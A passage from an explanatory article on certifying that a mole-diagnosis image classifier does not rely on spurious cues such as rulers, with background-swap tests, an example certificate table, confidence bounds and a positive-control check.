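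An auditor could also cover unlisted concepts by changing a whole region of the picture instead of a named concept. They could cut out each mole with some surrounding skin and place it on the background of a randomly chosen picture. If the diagnosis stays the same in all 300 independent pairs, the auditor can be 95% confident that such swaps change at most 1% of diagnoses. This test covers rulers, tags, dark corners and even markings that nobody thought of, as long as they are common enough among the swapped backgrounds. A marking found in one picture in 10,000 would probably never appear in the test. The swap also can't detect reliance on something inside the mole or spread over the whole picture, such as blur.

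### What a certificate should contain

A certificate for one concept could fit on a page. This is what an invented one for rulers might include:

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Classifier | Version 3, with the decision threshold used in the clinic |
| Concept | Any ruler or printed scale that is at least partly visible, with example pictures of borderline cases |
| Claim | Adding or removing a ruler changes the diagnosis in fewer than 2% of pictures |
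| Population | Adults photographed at two named hospitals in 2026, chosen at random, one picture per patient |
| Edits | 300 pairs, half adding a ruler and half removing one, and how someone made them |
| Checks | Two people who couldn't see the classifier's output accepted 240 pairs |
| Result | No changed diagnoses, so an upper bound of 1.2% at 95% confidence |
| Other tests | No other concepts tested, and the margin fixed before the test |
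| Not covered | Changes in the probability that leave the diagnosis the same, other hospitals, other markings |

The direction of the edits matters because a classifier's score for a diagnosis may already be so high that adding a ruler can't change the diagnosis, while removing one could. The example has only about 120 accepted pairs for each direction, which gives a bound of about 2.5% for either alone. A hospital that uses rulers in every picture should ask for more pairs that remove them.

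The certificate also needs evidence that the pairs could have revealed an effect. The auditor can test them on a second classifier deliberately trained to rely on rulers. If the second classifier's diagnosis changes in 60% of the pairs, the first classifier's unchanged diagnoses are evidence that it does not rely on rulers. If the second classifier's diagnosis changes in only 2%, the edited rulers may be too faint or too unlike real ones, and the auditor should make new pairs before certifying the first classifier.

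Retraining the classifier invalidates the certificate, and a new camera, a different threshold or a new type of ruler may also invalidate it. Repeating the test on a new version of the classifier takes little work, since the same checked pairs can be reused as long as nobody has trained or tuned the classifier on them.
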